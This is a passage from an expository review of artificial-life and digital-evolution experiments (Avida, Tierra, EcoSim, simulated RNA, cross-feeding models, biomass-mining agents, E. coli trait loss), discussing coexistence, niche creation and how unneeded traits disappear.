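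Species in the same community were close to 90° apart on average, which supports the idea that the clusters are real. But members of the same species were also almost 45° apart on average at an inflow of 10, where the number of species was highest. Chow attributes this partly to the high mutation rate, which surrounds each species with a cloud of mutants, and accepts that some clusters may contain distinct groups. The figure of 3.5 is therefore approximate. The invasion tests are better evidence of coexistence, because a species' recovery from rarity doesn't depend on the cutoff.

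### Communities that keep changing

A balance between species may not last. Chow and colleagues sometimes saw a new species drive out two existing ones, though the number of species often recovered afterwards. Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues (2013) examined this turnover in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, using 100 populations that evolved for a million updates with an inflow of 10. In other sets of runs, they removed organisms at random halfway through, leaving between 1 and 500 survivors.

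The untouched populations ended with 3.55 species on average. Even populations cut to a single organism, which had to evolve every other species again, ended with a similar number and used the nine resources in almost the same proportions overall. However, the species divided the resources among themselves differently.

Olson and colleagues measured this change by matching the species in two communities as closely as possible and adding up the differences in resource use between matched species. At the halfway point, unrelated populations differed from one another by 2.66 on this scale. After another half a million updates, or about 25,000 generations, the untouched populations differed from their earlier selves by 2.07, nearly 80% of the difference between unrelated populations. Some of the change over time may be noise, since the boundaries between species are uncertain even at a single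 moment.

The number of species can therefore stay stable while the resources they use keep changing. In this world, a unit of each resource is worth the same, so switching between two equally abundant resources brings no gain or loss, and drift can move species from one to another. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that unequal rewards might reduce this switching. A community can also keep its species without constant turnover. In one of Chow's four-species runs, the resources each species used did not change from about update 130,000 until the run ended at update 400,000.

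### Diversity and the evolution of EQU

Limited resources affect both how many species evolve and which abilities evolve. Walker found that EQU, the hardest of the nine functions, evolved more often when resources could be used up than when they were unlimited. At an inflow of 100 units per update, it evolved in 171 of 200 populations. Across inflow rates, the evolution of EQU correlated strongly with diversity.

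Diversity might help because a varied population tries a wider range of genomes. Walker found that populations at intermediate inflows explored regions where EQU was common, while populations with unlimited resources did not. But EQU was most frequent at a somewhat higher inflow than diversity was, so diversity probably isn't the whole explanation.

Another possible cause is that depletion makes old abilities cheaper to lose. In Walker's experiments, a function multiplied an organism's processor speed by

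$$2^{V \times A}$$

where *V* is the function's difficulty, from 1 for NOT to 5 for EQU, and *A* is the amount of resource the organism obtains, up to one unit. Consider a mutation that creates EQU but destroys NOT and NOR, for which *V* is 4. With unlimited resources, *A* is always 1. The organism gains a factor of 32 and loses factors of 2 and 16, so it gains nothing.

Now suppose that other organisms have depleted the resources for NOT and NOR until *A* is 0.1 for each, while the resource for EQU is untouched. The two old functions together now multiply the organism's speed by only about 1.4, so exchanging them for EQU makes it nearly 23 times as fast. The mutation is the same in both worlds, but competition has reduced how much speed the organism gives up by losing the old functions. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely also lost functions on its way to EQU, but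 the rewards for those functions never fell in that experiment.

Walker tested this explanation with a different set of rewards, under which trading a function for a harder one always brought a net benefit. Walker concluded that EQU had evolved more often partly because organisms lost less by making such trades. The resource depletion that allows species to coexist can therefore also help a population give up abilities that would otherwise be too valuable to lose.

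### Species that can interbreed

Organisms with two parents face an extra obstacle to splitting into species, because interbreeding mixes the genes of diverging groups and may keep them from ever separating. Gras, Golestani and colleagues (2015), in *Speciation without Pre-Defined Fitness Functions*, studied this problem in EcoSim, a simulated world of grass, prey and predators. They point out that most earlier models of speciation specify in advance which traits or places favour which organisms, and wanted to know whether species would form without such rules.

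EcoSim has a grid of a million cells and about 250,000 individuals at a time. Each individual inherits a network that connects what it perceives, such as a nearby predator, to internal states such as fear, and then to actions such as fleeing, eating or breeding. Offspring inherit a mix of their parents' networks, with mutations. Individuals die when they run out of energy or reach their maximum age. Selection is therefore implicit, although the designers set how much energy individuals gain and use. For example, a prey animal gains 250 units of energy from a unit of grass and uses about 110 to breed.

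The team ran ten simulations under each of five sets of conditions. Only one set prevented parents from breeding with each other if they were genetically too different. In some sets, newborns appeared beside a parent, which kept relatives close together, and in others, anywhere in the world.

| Natural selection | Newborns stay near a parent | Parents must be similar | Average number of prey clusters |
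|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 44 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54 |
| Yes | No | No | 62 |
| No | No | No | 65,600 |
| No | Yes | No | 66,100 |

With selection, the prey eventually formed around 55 clusters of several thousand members each, and many of these clusters lasted for thousands of time steps. Without selection, the prey formed tens of thousands of clusters of two or three individuals, and these soon vanished. Selection seems to have kept each cluster together by removing individuals whose combinations of behaviours worked badly. Preventing dissimilar parents from breeding made little difference to the final pattern.

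The conditions compared in the table differ in more than selection. To remove selection, the team replaced the inherited networks with random movement and used equations to determine births and deaths. This also removed feeding, hunting and the tendency to gather in groups. The results show that behaviour and its consequences mattered, but they can't separate the effect of selection from the other effects of behaviour.

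The species count also depends partly on how species are defined. EcoSim splits a cluster in two whenever the genetic differences within it pass an arbitrary threshold. If mutations accumulate without being removed, the program keeps splitting clusters, which is how the runs without selection reached 65,000 "species". Gras and colleagues agree that these aren't really species. In trial runs, they found that changing the threshold mostly altered how quickly the pattern appeared. With selection, the clusters were also more compact and better separated than random groupings, which a threshold alone would not guarantee.

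If the clusters are becoming separate species, matings between them should become rare or produce less successful offspring. About 90% of the matings between two sister clusters took place within 100 time steps of their split, and hybrids had 10–12% lower fitness on average. Individuals could not recognise their own species, so the team attributes the decline in mating to sister clusters moving apart. Distance, rather than any inherited barrier, would then explain much of the separation. The lower fitness of hybrids is better evidence of biological divergence, but most hybrids could still pass genes between the clusters.

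## How organisms create niches for one another

Chow and colleagues supplied the niches in their experiments as nine resources, which would have kept flowing in even if every organism had died. But some niches exist only because other organisms do. A tapeworm needs a gut to live in, so nobody could find its niche by listing the chemicals in a landscape.

How much of the diversity comes from the designer depends partly on whether the designer supplies the niches or the organisms create them. A world with nine supplied resources has room for at most nine specialists that each live on a different one. If organisms create niches, each new type may make room for another, and the designer doesn't have to list the niches in advance. But the designer still has to write the rules for how organisms can affect one another, and the results depend heavily on those rules.

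### Tierra's parasites

Tierra had no built-in niches, but programs soon evolved that used other programs' code to reproduce. When a Tierran program jumps to its copying routine, the system normally finds the matching pattern in the program's own code. If a mutation removes the copying routine but leaves the jump to it, the system finds no match inside the program, so it searches further along the soup and may find one in a neighbour. The shortened program's processor then runs the neighbour's routine. That processor still holds the shortened program's location and length, so it copies the shortened program rather than the neighbour.

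In *parasites*, Ray (1996) counts parasitism among the first ecological adaptations he discovered. The parasites had shed almost half of their code, which left them less to copy, so they could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts. In one run that Ray illustrates, the hosts were 80 instructions long and the parasites 45.

A Tierran parasite uses its own processor, so it takes no processor time from its host. It competes with the host for memory, where its small size is an advantage, but it needs a host's copying routine to reproduce. As parasites fill memory, hosts become scarce and more parasites have no copying routine within reach. With mutation switched off, host and parasite populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey. This is negative frequency-dependent selection again, but here the resource being depleted is the host.

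Hosts then evolved resistance. According to an account of Tierra in the archive of the arts festival Ars Electronica, immune hosts have code that fails to retain a program's location and length, so a parasite that runs this code loses the location of its own instructions. The immune host compensates by measuring itself again before every replication, which takes extra time. In the run that Ray illustrates, immune hosts of 79 instructions came to dominate memory and the parasites were close to extinction. In some other runs, parasites overcame this defence by evolving to measure themselves before each replication too.

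A parasite's processor executes its host's code, which let some hosts go beyond resistance and capture that processor. Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, describes programs that use a captured processor alongside their own to make two offspring at once. These hyper-parasites could quickly eliminate the parasites, leaving a soup full of close relatives. The Tierra page *social hyper-parasites* reports that a type 61 instructions long, which could copy itself only in groups, then took over. To return to the start of its cycle, each of these programs looks for a pattern that lies at the end of its genome instead of the beginning, so it needs a similar program beside it. Cheats later invaded these groups.

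Ray told Messenger that he'd had "no idea" such types would appear, and he had not written a parasite into Tierra. But every step in the sequence depends on his decision to let programs execute their neighbours' code. Pattern matching matters too, because it makes a program that lacks a routine search its neighbourhood for one. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* (Takeuchi and Hogeweg, 2008) cites a later report that Tierra's ecology tended to disappear as the programs evolved to copy themselves better.

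### A chain of niches among simulated molecules

In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's model, parasites created a niche for another species. The organisms are simulated RNA molecules of 50 bases each, on a grid of 512 by 512 squares. G pairs strongly with C, and A pairs less strongly with U, and these pairings determine how a molecule folds. A molecule can copy another if it folds into one particular shape, its loose end binds to a loose end of the other, and there is an empty square next to the pair. Copying introduces mutations, and molecules decay at random. The model does not use a score to select which molecules multiply.

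Each simulation began with identical copies of one molecule that could copy its own kind. Its descendants became what Takeuchi and Hogeweg call the C-catalyst, which binds other molecules with a C-rich end. A catalyst can't be copied while it is copying another molecule, but a molecule that never copies others is always available to be copied. Mutants that had the wrong shape for copying but had G-rich ends, which the C-catalyst binds strongly, therefore had an advantage, and they evolved into the G-parasite. This parasite hindered the C-catalyst, which gave an advantage to any catalyst that did not copy the parasite. The A-catalyst, which binds with an A-rich end, evolved as a result, and at low mutation rates a U-parasite evolved that exploited it.

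| Type | Copies other molecules | What its way of living depends on |
|---|---|---|
| C-catalyst | Yes | Others of its own kind |
| G-parasite | No | C-catalysts, which copy it |
| A-catalyst | Yes | G-parasites, which hold back the C-catalyst |
| U-parasite | No | A-catalysts, which copy it |

The A-catalyst and the C-catalyst compete for empty squares. The C-catalyst displaces the A-catalyst when the G-parasite is absent, but the reverse happens when it is present. The parasite therefore creates a niche for the A-catalyst by living on the C-catalyst.

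The four types spread across the grid in waves, with catalysts at the front and their parasites behind. C-catalysts advance into areas that A-catalysts occupy, and A-catalysts advance into the parasite-filled rear of the C-catalysts' waves, so neither type disappears. This coexistence depends on spatial structure; when Takeuchi and Hogeweg mixed the molecules thoroughly, every population quickly went extinct.

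The length of the chain depended on the mutation rate. There was one species at 0.015 mutations per base, two at 0.013, three at 0.008 and four at 0.004, although the U-parasite died out when the researchers continued the 0.004 run. They argue that frequent harmful mutations handicap a parasite most while it is still new and poorly adapted. If the G-parasite can't become established, the A-catalyst has no niche.

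Takeuchi and Hogeweg chose which shape makes a molecule a catalyst and decided that molecules recognise one another by their loose ends. Eörs Szathmáry, who reviewed the paper, objected that a well-studied natural enzyme for copying RNA does not recognise its templates in this way, and that other rules might give very different results. He also disliked the word "species" for molecules that never exchange genetic material. Takeuchi and Hogeweg responded by adding recombination. Distinct types still evolved, but more slowly, and the U-parasite often failed to appear. The rules also limited the chain of new types, which stopped growing once the molecules had exploited all four bases.

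### Parasites and complex traits in Avida

Parasites can also affect which abilities their hosts evolve. Avida's developers built in parasites that live inside a host and, unlike Tierra's, take processor time from it. As Fortuna and colleagues explain, a parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic functions. For example, a parasite that performs NOT can infect a host that performs NOT and AND. The host's descendants can escape by losing NOT, until parasites evolve that perform AND. Adding OR would not protect them, because they would still share NOT with the parasite. Hosts that perform only difficult functions should be safe for longer, since parasites take longer to evolve those.

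In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) report that coevolution between digital hosts and parasites can produce both complex traits and more evolvable genomes, which are better able to generate useful new variants. This partly answers Taylor's complaint that Avida's organisms became complex only because experimenters gave larger rewards for harder functions. Parasites can create a pressure towards complexity that doesn't come from the size of the rewards.

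The answer is only partial because the experimenters still supply the list of functions and the matching rule that makes those functions a defence. That rule alone can't favour complexity. A host that performed no functions would share none with any parasite and would be completely resistant, so functions must also bring hosts some benefit. Fortuna and colleagues note that experimenters can adjust the environment to control the costs and benefits of resistance. Parasitism is also more of a built-in niche here than it was in Tierra. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, which uses Avida's parasites, explains that free-living organisms cannot evolve into parasites or the reverse, and that only one parasite can infect a host at a time.

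### Living on another type's waste

In cross-feeding, one type lives on the by-products of another. The best-known laboratory case comes from Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, in which researchers move 1% of each population into fresh glucose medium every day. In one of the 12 populations, a type called L grows on glucose and gives off acetate, and a type called S grows mainly on the acetate. The two have coexisted for more than 55,000 generations. In *Beware batch culture* (2017), Rocabert, Knibbe and colleagues built a simulation to find out what makes such a pair last.

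In the model, numbers stand for chemicals, and the world supplies only chemical 10. An organism's genes encode pumps, which move a chemical into or out of the cell, and enzymes, which turn one chemical into another. The prime-numbered chemicals are essential, and an organism's score is their total concentration inside it. Too much of any one chemical is fatal, so an organism can't succeed by accumulating a single prime. When a place on the grid becomes empty, the neighbour with the highest score divides into it. Selection therefore uses an explicit fitness function, but the function doesn't reward organisms for releasing by-products or consuming them. Organisms release by-products mostly when they die and their contents spill into the surroundings.

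The team ran 12 populations for about 50,000 generations under each of two feeding schedules. In the periodic worlds, they emptied the surroundings every 333 time steps, or about seven generations, and added a large dose of chemical 10. In the continuous worlds, they added a little at every step. Both schedules supplied equivalent amounts of the chemical over the long term. Type A organisms take up chemical 10 and may also take up by-products, while type B organisms live on by-products alone.

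Type B appeared under both schedules, but in the continuous worlds it always vanished quickly. In 5 of the 12 periodic worlds, A and B became separate lineages that both survived to the end. In all five, the population began as type A, filled its surroundings with by-products, and then split into two lineages. One lineage lost its ability to take up chemical 10 a few hundred generations after the split, so the loss completed a specialisation that had already begun and did not cause the split.

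Seasons help A and B coexist because each does best at a different time. Just after a refill, there is plenty of chemical 10 and nothing else outside the cells, so A multiplies while B falls behind. As A uses up its food, by-products accumulate and B catches up. In populations started with different proportions of the two, B's share grew if it was rare and shrank if it was common. A mutation that improves A can therefore spread among the A organisms without displacing B. In the continuous worlds, a successful A mutant eventually replaced everything else.

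The seasons also had to be regular for lineages to stay apart for long. When refills came at random intervals with the same average length, the last common ancestor of the whole population had lived only about 12,000 time steps earlier on average, compared with about 71,000 in the periodic worlds and about 14,000 in the continuous ones.

Rocabert and colleagues also moved established pairs into continuous worlds for another 500,000 steps. Pairs that had just separated survived together in 6% of these runs, and pairs with a long shared history survived in 50%. In control runs that stayed periodic, the figures were 18% and 78%. The failures usually began when A, without large doses of food to process, evolved to produce fewer kinds of essential chemical. In the population the team examined most closely, B lived on chemicals 2, 3, 5 and 7. Whenever A stopped making one of these, B died out,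 but B survived when A stopped making only 17 or 23. In a few runs B replaced A instead, and the whole population died out because nothing was left to produce B's food.

So two types can balance each other for hundreds of generations, and a single mutation can still end that balance. The team therefore questions laboratory results in which cross-feeding looked stable under continuous feeding, since those experiments lasted at most 1,900 generations.

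Over the long run in the periodic worlds, the genomes of both types shrank:

| Average | A, after the split | A, at the end | B, after the split | B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome size (units) | 257 | 190 | 275 | 203 |
| Non-coding units | 6.4 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Enzyme genes per reaction (redundancy) | 8.2 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Kinds of essential chemical taken up | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
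| Kinds of essential chemical produced | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

The last two rows show that the types diverged. A came to rely on chemical 10 and made more products from it, while B took up a wider range of products and made fewer. Both genomes also shrank, for reasons that are less clear. Fewer than 2 of the 67 units that A lost and fewer than 6 of the 72 that B lost were non-coding, so most of the loss was of working or formerly working genes. Mutation tends to erode genes that an organism no longer needs, but the feeding schedule may matter as much here. When food arrives in large doses, many copies of one enzyme can raise its product to a fatal level. The genomes of A organisms averaged about 227 units in the periodic worlds, compared with 346 in the continuous worlds, where that danger was smaller.

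The designers fixed the score, the fatal concentrations and the timing of the refills, and the result depends on all three. They did not specify type B or its food. They imposed the first season, but the second occurs because A's by-products accumulate.

In an earlier Avida experiment, Johnson and Wilke's *Evolution of resource competition between mutually dependent digital organisms* (2004), the dependence was mutual. As Rocabert and colleagues describe it, two species coexisted by cross-feeding in a closed world with only two possible chemicals. The designers had already decided what could serve as food and waste, which left much less for evolution to discover. Johnson and Wilke also didn't vary how the environment changed over time, so their experiment can't show whether seasons matter.

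Even when organisms can feed on each other's waste, they sometimes evolve to recycle resources alone. Crombach and Hogeweg (2009), in *Evolution of resource cycling in ecosystems and individuals*, simulated about 9,000 organisms in a world with a fixed amount of resources, where whatever one organism excreted became food for others. When organisms stayed where they were born, a lineage could shape the supply in its own neighbourhood, and self-sufficient organisms tended to evolve. When the researchers moved every organism to a random place at each step, cross-feeding lineages were more common. Stronger selection for processing the resource at hand had a similar effect. In additional tests by Rocabert and colleagues, every well-mixed population under periodic feeding evolved a stable A and B pair. Mixing favoured cross-feeding in both models, yet it destroyed the RNA populations. A likely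 reason is that the RNA catalysts survive by spreading away from their parasites, whereas a cross-feeder only needs waste to reach it.

### Agents that mine the land

Organisms can also create a niche by changing the landscape, even without feeding on one another directly. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated agents that need water, energy and biomass. A small neural network controls each agent. The agents receive no reward and do not learn during their lives, so the network's weights change only through mutation when a parent copies them to its offspring. Agents reproduce once they have gathered enough resources, and die of injury, old age or a shortage of something they need.

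The total biomass in the world stays constant. A living agent carries some of it, and when the agent dies, its biomass stays on that spot until another agent eats it. This rule led to extinction in one run of the Beach world, which is part water and part dry land, on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of the agents in the water wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died. By step 50,000, their remains had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land, and the population was shrinking because too little was left in the water. By step 125,000, almost all of the biomass was on land, and the last agent died at around step 185,000.

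Those agents could sense their own condition and the resources in their cell, but not direction. In a second run, the team added a compass. The population at first shrank in the same way, but around step 150,000 some agents began to travel inland, eat and return to the water, which the team calls mining. Within another 50,000 steps the miners had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps.

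The team repeated the experiment in worlds of five sizes, with four runs of each kind. They counted a run as mining if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

| World size (cells) | Starting agents | Compass: runs with mining | Compass: extinctions | No compass: runs with mining | No compass: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
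| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

There were only four runs per condition, but a larger set of 192 runs showed the same pattern. Populations died out at about 25 times the rate in worlds of 128 by 128 cells as in worlds of 512 by 512. Mining began at about six times the rate in the larger worlds, and a compass raised the rate about 35-fold.

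Bejjani and colleagues argue that a large world is more than many small ones side by side. They compared 4 large runs with 64 small ones of the same total area, and mining appeared in every large run but unreliably in the small ones. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a large world also has more chances to produce miners. A world of 512 by 512 cells has the area of 16 small worlds. If each of those had a one in four chance of producing miners, at least one of the 16 would succeed 99% of the time, and its miners' descendants could spread along the shore. Agents could also recolonise places where others had died out. These two effects might explain much of the advantage, which fits the team's suggestion that larger populations try more variations.

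The largest populations, with more than 60,000 agents, came from a different set of runs in an Ocean world, where agents could see nearby cells and attack one another. An agent that kills another can eat what its victim drops, so prey are another niche that exists only because of other organisms. In the largest Ocean world, agents with vision made about three kills for every four attacks, while blind agents attacked more often but made about one kill for every four attacks.

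The designers did not reward mining, but they built in most of the conditions for it. Some biomass lay on land from the start, so the agents enriched that niche rather than creating it. Biomass never decays or drifts back to sea, and water flows downhill, which keeps food and drink apart. The designers also gave some populations a compass, which was more useful on some terrains than others. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and all eight populations with a compass evolved mining there. No rule that simple works on the shores of a lake or a channel, where only five of eight did. Three of the four island populations without a compass still evolved mining.

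These experiments also did not test whether miners and other agents persist as separate types, a test Rocabert's team did run for A and B. They show a population changing its own opportunities, which need not split it into species. The opportunity to mine is also temporary, because miners use up the biomass. In one of the largest Beach worlds, biomass built up again at the ends of the beach after the first miners had cleared it, and groups of agents there evolved mining again.

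## How traits that are not needed disappear

Organisms that specialise often lose abilities. In the simulation by Rocabert and colleagues, the lineage that lived on by-products eventually could no longer take up the chemical that the environment supplied. A trait can be dispensable in more than one way, so saying that it was not needed does not fully explain why it disappeared.

An unused trait brings an organism no benefit in its present environment. A duplicated trait is useful, but something else in the organism does the same job, so losing one has no effect while the other still works. A harmful trait reduces reproduction, usually by taking time or energy. A trait can be both unused and harmful. In a world that rewards only EQU, an Avida organism gains nothing by performing NOT and wastes any processor time it uses only for NOT. The same code would double the organism's speed in a world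 that rewards NOT.

### Three routes to losing a trait

Blind cave animals show why the cause of a trait's loss can be hard to identify. In the dark, mutations that damage the eyes no longer reduce reproduction, so they may simply build up, a process called mutation accumulation. Alternatively, a mutation that sharpens another sense might also disrupt eye development. This would be antagonistic pleiotropy, in which one mutation improves one trait while damaging another. Eyes might also be a burden in themselves. *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms* (Ostrowski, 2005) recounts Darwin's suggestion that this is true for burrowing rodents, because their eyes are prone to infection. For self-copying programs the usual burden is time, so the equivalent route is selection for faster copying.

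Mutation accumulation should proceed at a steady rate. Suppose a population has *N* members and each newborn has a chance *u* of carrying a new mutation that doesn't affect fitness. About *N* × *u* such mutations appear in each generation, and each has a 1 in *N* chance of taking over the population by drift. On average, then, *u* of them take over per generation, whatever the population's size. Antagonistic pleiotropy should cause most of its losses early, because a population in a new environment usually makes its largest improvements first.

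The routes should also lead to different results if a researcher reverses the loss, either by undoing the mutation or by restoring the trait with new code elsewhere in the genome.

| Route | When losses should occur | Fitness after undoing the mutation | Fitness after restoring the trait elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation accumulation | Steadily, and faster at higher mutation rates | About the same | About the same |
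| Antagonistic pleiotropy | Mostly while adaptation is fast | Lower, because the other trait loses its improvement | About the same |
| Cheaper or faster copying | Whenever a mutation saves enough time | Lower, because the cost returns | Lower, because the cost returns |

These predictions are for pure cases. A slightly harmful loss can also hitchhike with a beneficial mutation, and undoing the loss would then raise fitness. Researchers often don't separate the last two routes. Ostrowski counts both as antagonistic pleiotropy, because in both a mutation helps in the current environment but removes an ability that would be useful in another.

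### How long an unused function lasts

Suppose a function depends on 10 sites in the genome, each site has a 0.005 chance of mutating per generation, and a mutation at any of them destroys the function. The chance that all 10 stay unmutated for one generation is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. Without selection, half of lineages will have lost the function after about 14 generations.

Now suppose that 8 of the 10 sites also serve a function that the environment rewards. A mutation at one of those 8 destroys the rewarded function too, and if selection removes every lineage in which this happens, only the other 2 sites can decay. The half-life rises to about 69 generations. With *n* exposed sites and a mutation chance of *μ* per site, it is

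$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{n \ln(1-\mu)}$$

| Exposed sites | Half-life in generations | Lineages that still have the function after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 28 | 8% |
| 2 | 69 | 37% |
| 1 | 138 | 61% |
| 0 | No decay | 100% |

This function earns no reward in any of the rows. How long it lasts depends on how much of its code also serves other functions.

### Generalists in a world that rewards one function

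Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2007) tested what happens to unneeded functions in Avida. They first evolved ten populations in the world that rewards all nine logic functions and took the most common genotype from each. Each of these ten ancestors could perform six to nine functions, including EQU. They then started ten populations from each ancestor and let all 100 evolve for 100,000 updates in a world that rewarded only EQU. Organisms now earned the reward every time they performed EQU, instead of once in their lives.

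Every population became fitter, and most evolved to perform EQU tens or hundreds of times per reproductive cycle. But only 7 of the 100 populations lost all of their unrewarded functions, and some kept about half of the functions their ancestor could perform.

For each population, Ostrowski traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common genotype at the end. She then measured how every genetic change along it affected fitness in the EQU-only world. Adding up her counts for all ten ancestors gives these totals:

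| Genetic changes on the lines of descent | Beneficial | Neutral or harmful | Share that was beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at least one unrewarded function | 167 | 303 | 36% |
| Removed none | 3,274 | 10,444 | 24% |

Nearly two-thirds of the changes that removed a function brought no benefit, so mutation accumulation was the more common cause of loss. But changes that removed a function were beneficial more often than other changes were in eight of the ten ancestors, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. From this, Ostrowski concludes that antagonistic pleiotropy was important. Her conclusion is consistent with the first result, because beneficial changes can be especially likely to remove functions without causing most of the losses. We can't tell from her counts how many of the 167 beneficial changes improved EQU at another function's expense and how many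 only saved processor time.

Ostrowski also varied the mutation rate. In runs of equal length, populations with higher rates usually lost functions faster. Having more mutations could alone explain this, so she ran a second comparison with shorter runs at higher mutation rates to keep the number of genetic changes per lineage similar.

| Mutations per genome per birth | Length of run in updates | Beneficial losses per population | Neutral or harmful losses per population |
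|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1.92 | 2.76 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1.67 | 3.03 |
| 0.3 | 33,000 | 1.38 | 3.20 |

The number of changes that caused a loss stayed at about 4.6 or 4.7 per population, but a smaller share of them were beneficial at higher mutation rates. Frequent mutation seems to interfere with the spread of beneficial mutations. Several may arise at once in competing lineages, so that only one can take over the population, or one may arise in a genome that also carries a harmful mutation. Ostrowski could not tell which kind of interference was responsible.

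Mutation rate and selection for EQU don't by themselves explain why particular functions survived. All ten populations from one ancestor kept OR, and all ten from another kept both AND and OR. To test whether mutation had not had enough time to destroy these functions, Ostrowski took the ancestor whose descendants had lost the least and removed the reward for EQU as well. All ten new populations lost every function, so mutation could easily have destroyed AND and OR, and selection for EQU must have been protecting them.

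To find out how, she replaced the instructions in each ancestor's genome one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, and recorded which functions still worked. In the ancestor whose descendants always kept OR, every instruction that OR needed was also necessary for EQU, so no single replacement could destroy OR and leave EQU intact. Across all the ancestors, functions that shared all their instructions with EQU were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival fell quickly as the number of unshared instructions rose. The idealised example has the same pattern, but here the overlap had evolved.

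Overlap even made some unrewarded functions more common. Among the ten populations from that ancestor, those that performed EQU more often also tended to perform OR more often (a correlation of 0.81), although OR earned no reward. Someone who looked only at the evolved organisms might well conclude that OR had been rewarded.

These functions could be lost despite the overlap. In further experiments, Ostrowski rewarded one function and punished another that shared its code, and found that most of them could still evolve independently. Shared code protects a function from gradual decay, but a population can often evolve to separate the two functions when that is advantageous.

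### Shrinking genomes in Tierra

Tierra shows selection for faster copying more clearly than Avida does, because Ray gave each program the same processor time regardless of its length. Longer programs therefore took longer to copy themselves, and genomes shrank. If copying takes the same time per instruction, a program that shrinks from 80 instructions to 60 copies itself in three-quarters of the time and can make a third more copies in the same period.

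The parasites went much further and dropped the copying routine itself, which they could do because they used their neighbours' routines. *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) describes a very similar result from test tubes in the 1960s. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues selected Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, for rapid replication while supplying it with the enzyme that copies its genome. The virus lost 83% of its genome and could no longer infect bacteria. Cooper calls this an obvious case of specialisation through direct selection, but suspects that such drastic streamlining may be unusual in nature.

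Tierra's rule for sharing out processor time can be adjusted, so it can also be used to test whether genomes shrink because of selection for speed. If they do, they should stop shrinking once each program gets time in proportion to its length. Unused code should keep accumulating mutations under either rule, because its decay does not depend on saving time. A population can therefore lose the function of a stretch of code without losing the code, and counting instructions would not reveal the loss.

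### When a signal stops mattering

Whether an organism needs a trait can depend on what other organisms do. In *Context matters* (2015), Weigel, Testa and colleagues studied this with mating signals in a version of Avida where organisms have two parents. One instruction broadcasts a signal, and another receives signals and chooses a mate. A receiver remembers the last eight signals and, if it has a preference, chooses the sender with the highest merit.

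Every population began with both instructions and evolved for about 700 generations. The team varied the strength of the preference, the population size (from about 340 to about 7,100 organisms) and the distance between the two instructions in the genome. In some populations organisms had to signal to mate, and in others a receiver that heard no signal mated at random.

Populations lost signalling on a large scale only when the preference was zero. A preference of 25% preserved it about as well as one of 100%. When signalling was optional and nobody preferred it, the signal decayed, though less predictably in small populations, where drift is stronger. When signalling was compulsory and the preference was zero, receivers could not identify a mate, so nobody mated and the population quickly died out. The distance between the instructions mattered only in the compulsory case, where populations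 were more likely to lose signals if the instructions were far apart.

Depending on the context, the same change, a loss of preference, therefore either made the signal useless or killed the population. How the optional signals disappeared is less certain. Weigel and colleagues describe them as neutral once the preference was gone, which would mean they were lost through mutation accumulation. But they also report that sending and receiving signals used processor time, so organisms that stopped may have had a small advantage. Repeating the experiment with signals that used no processor time would help separate the two explanations.

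### Bacteria that live on glucose

Lenski's 12 populations of *E. coli* have lived on glucose since 1988 and have had little need to grow on most other foods. Cooper reported in a 2000 thesis, and in a paper with Lenski based on it the same year, that after 20,000 generations the bacteria could on average use a narrower range of foods than their ancestor. Most losses came early, when beneficial mutations were spreading fastest. Three populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original rate, but they had not lost significantly more of these abilities than the others. Cooper concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help growth on glucose harm other abilities, was more important than mutation accumulation, in which mutations that damage unused abilities build up because selection does not remove them.

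All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper found several causes for this loss, although it had seemed to fit the account above particularly well. A mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes led to deletions unusually often, so mutants kept appearing in every population. Losing the genes also gave the bacteria an advantage of only 1 or 2% on glucose, and mutations with larger benefits in the same cells helped the deletions to spread. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* reports a later *E. coli* population in which a large deletion in the ribose genes also took over.

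The broader case for pleiotropy depended on a test of respiration, in which a dye shows whether cells are processing a food. Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the test in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* and found that measured respiration had declined even on glucose. This can't mean the cells had become worse at using glucose, because by generation 20,000 the populations were about 70% fitter on it than their ancestor. The cells seem to have become worse at reacting with the dye, whatever food they were given.

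The pair therefore measured growth directly, on foods chosen largely because the respiration test had shown widespread losses on them. The table shows how many times an evolved strain grew faster or slower than the ancestor on one of these foods.

| Strains | Faster at 20,000 generations | Slower at 20,000 | Faster at 50,000 | Slower at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High mutation rate | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
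| Ordinary mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |

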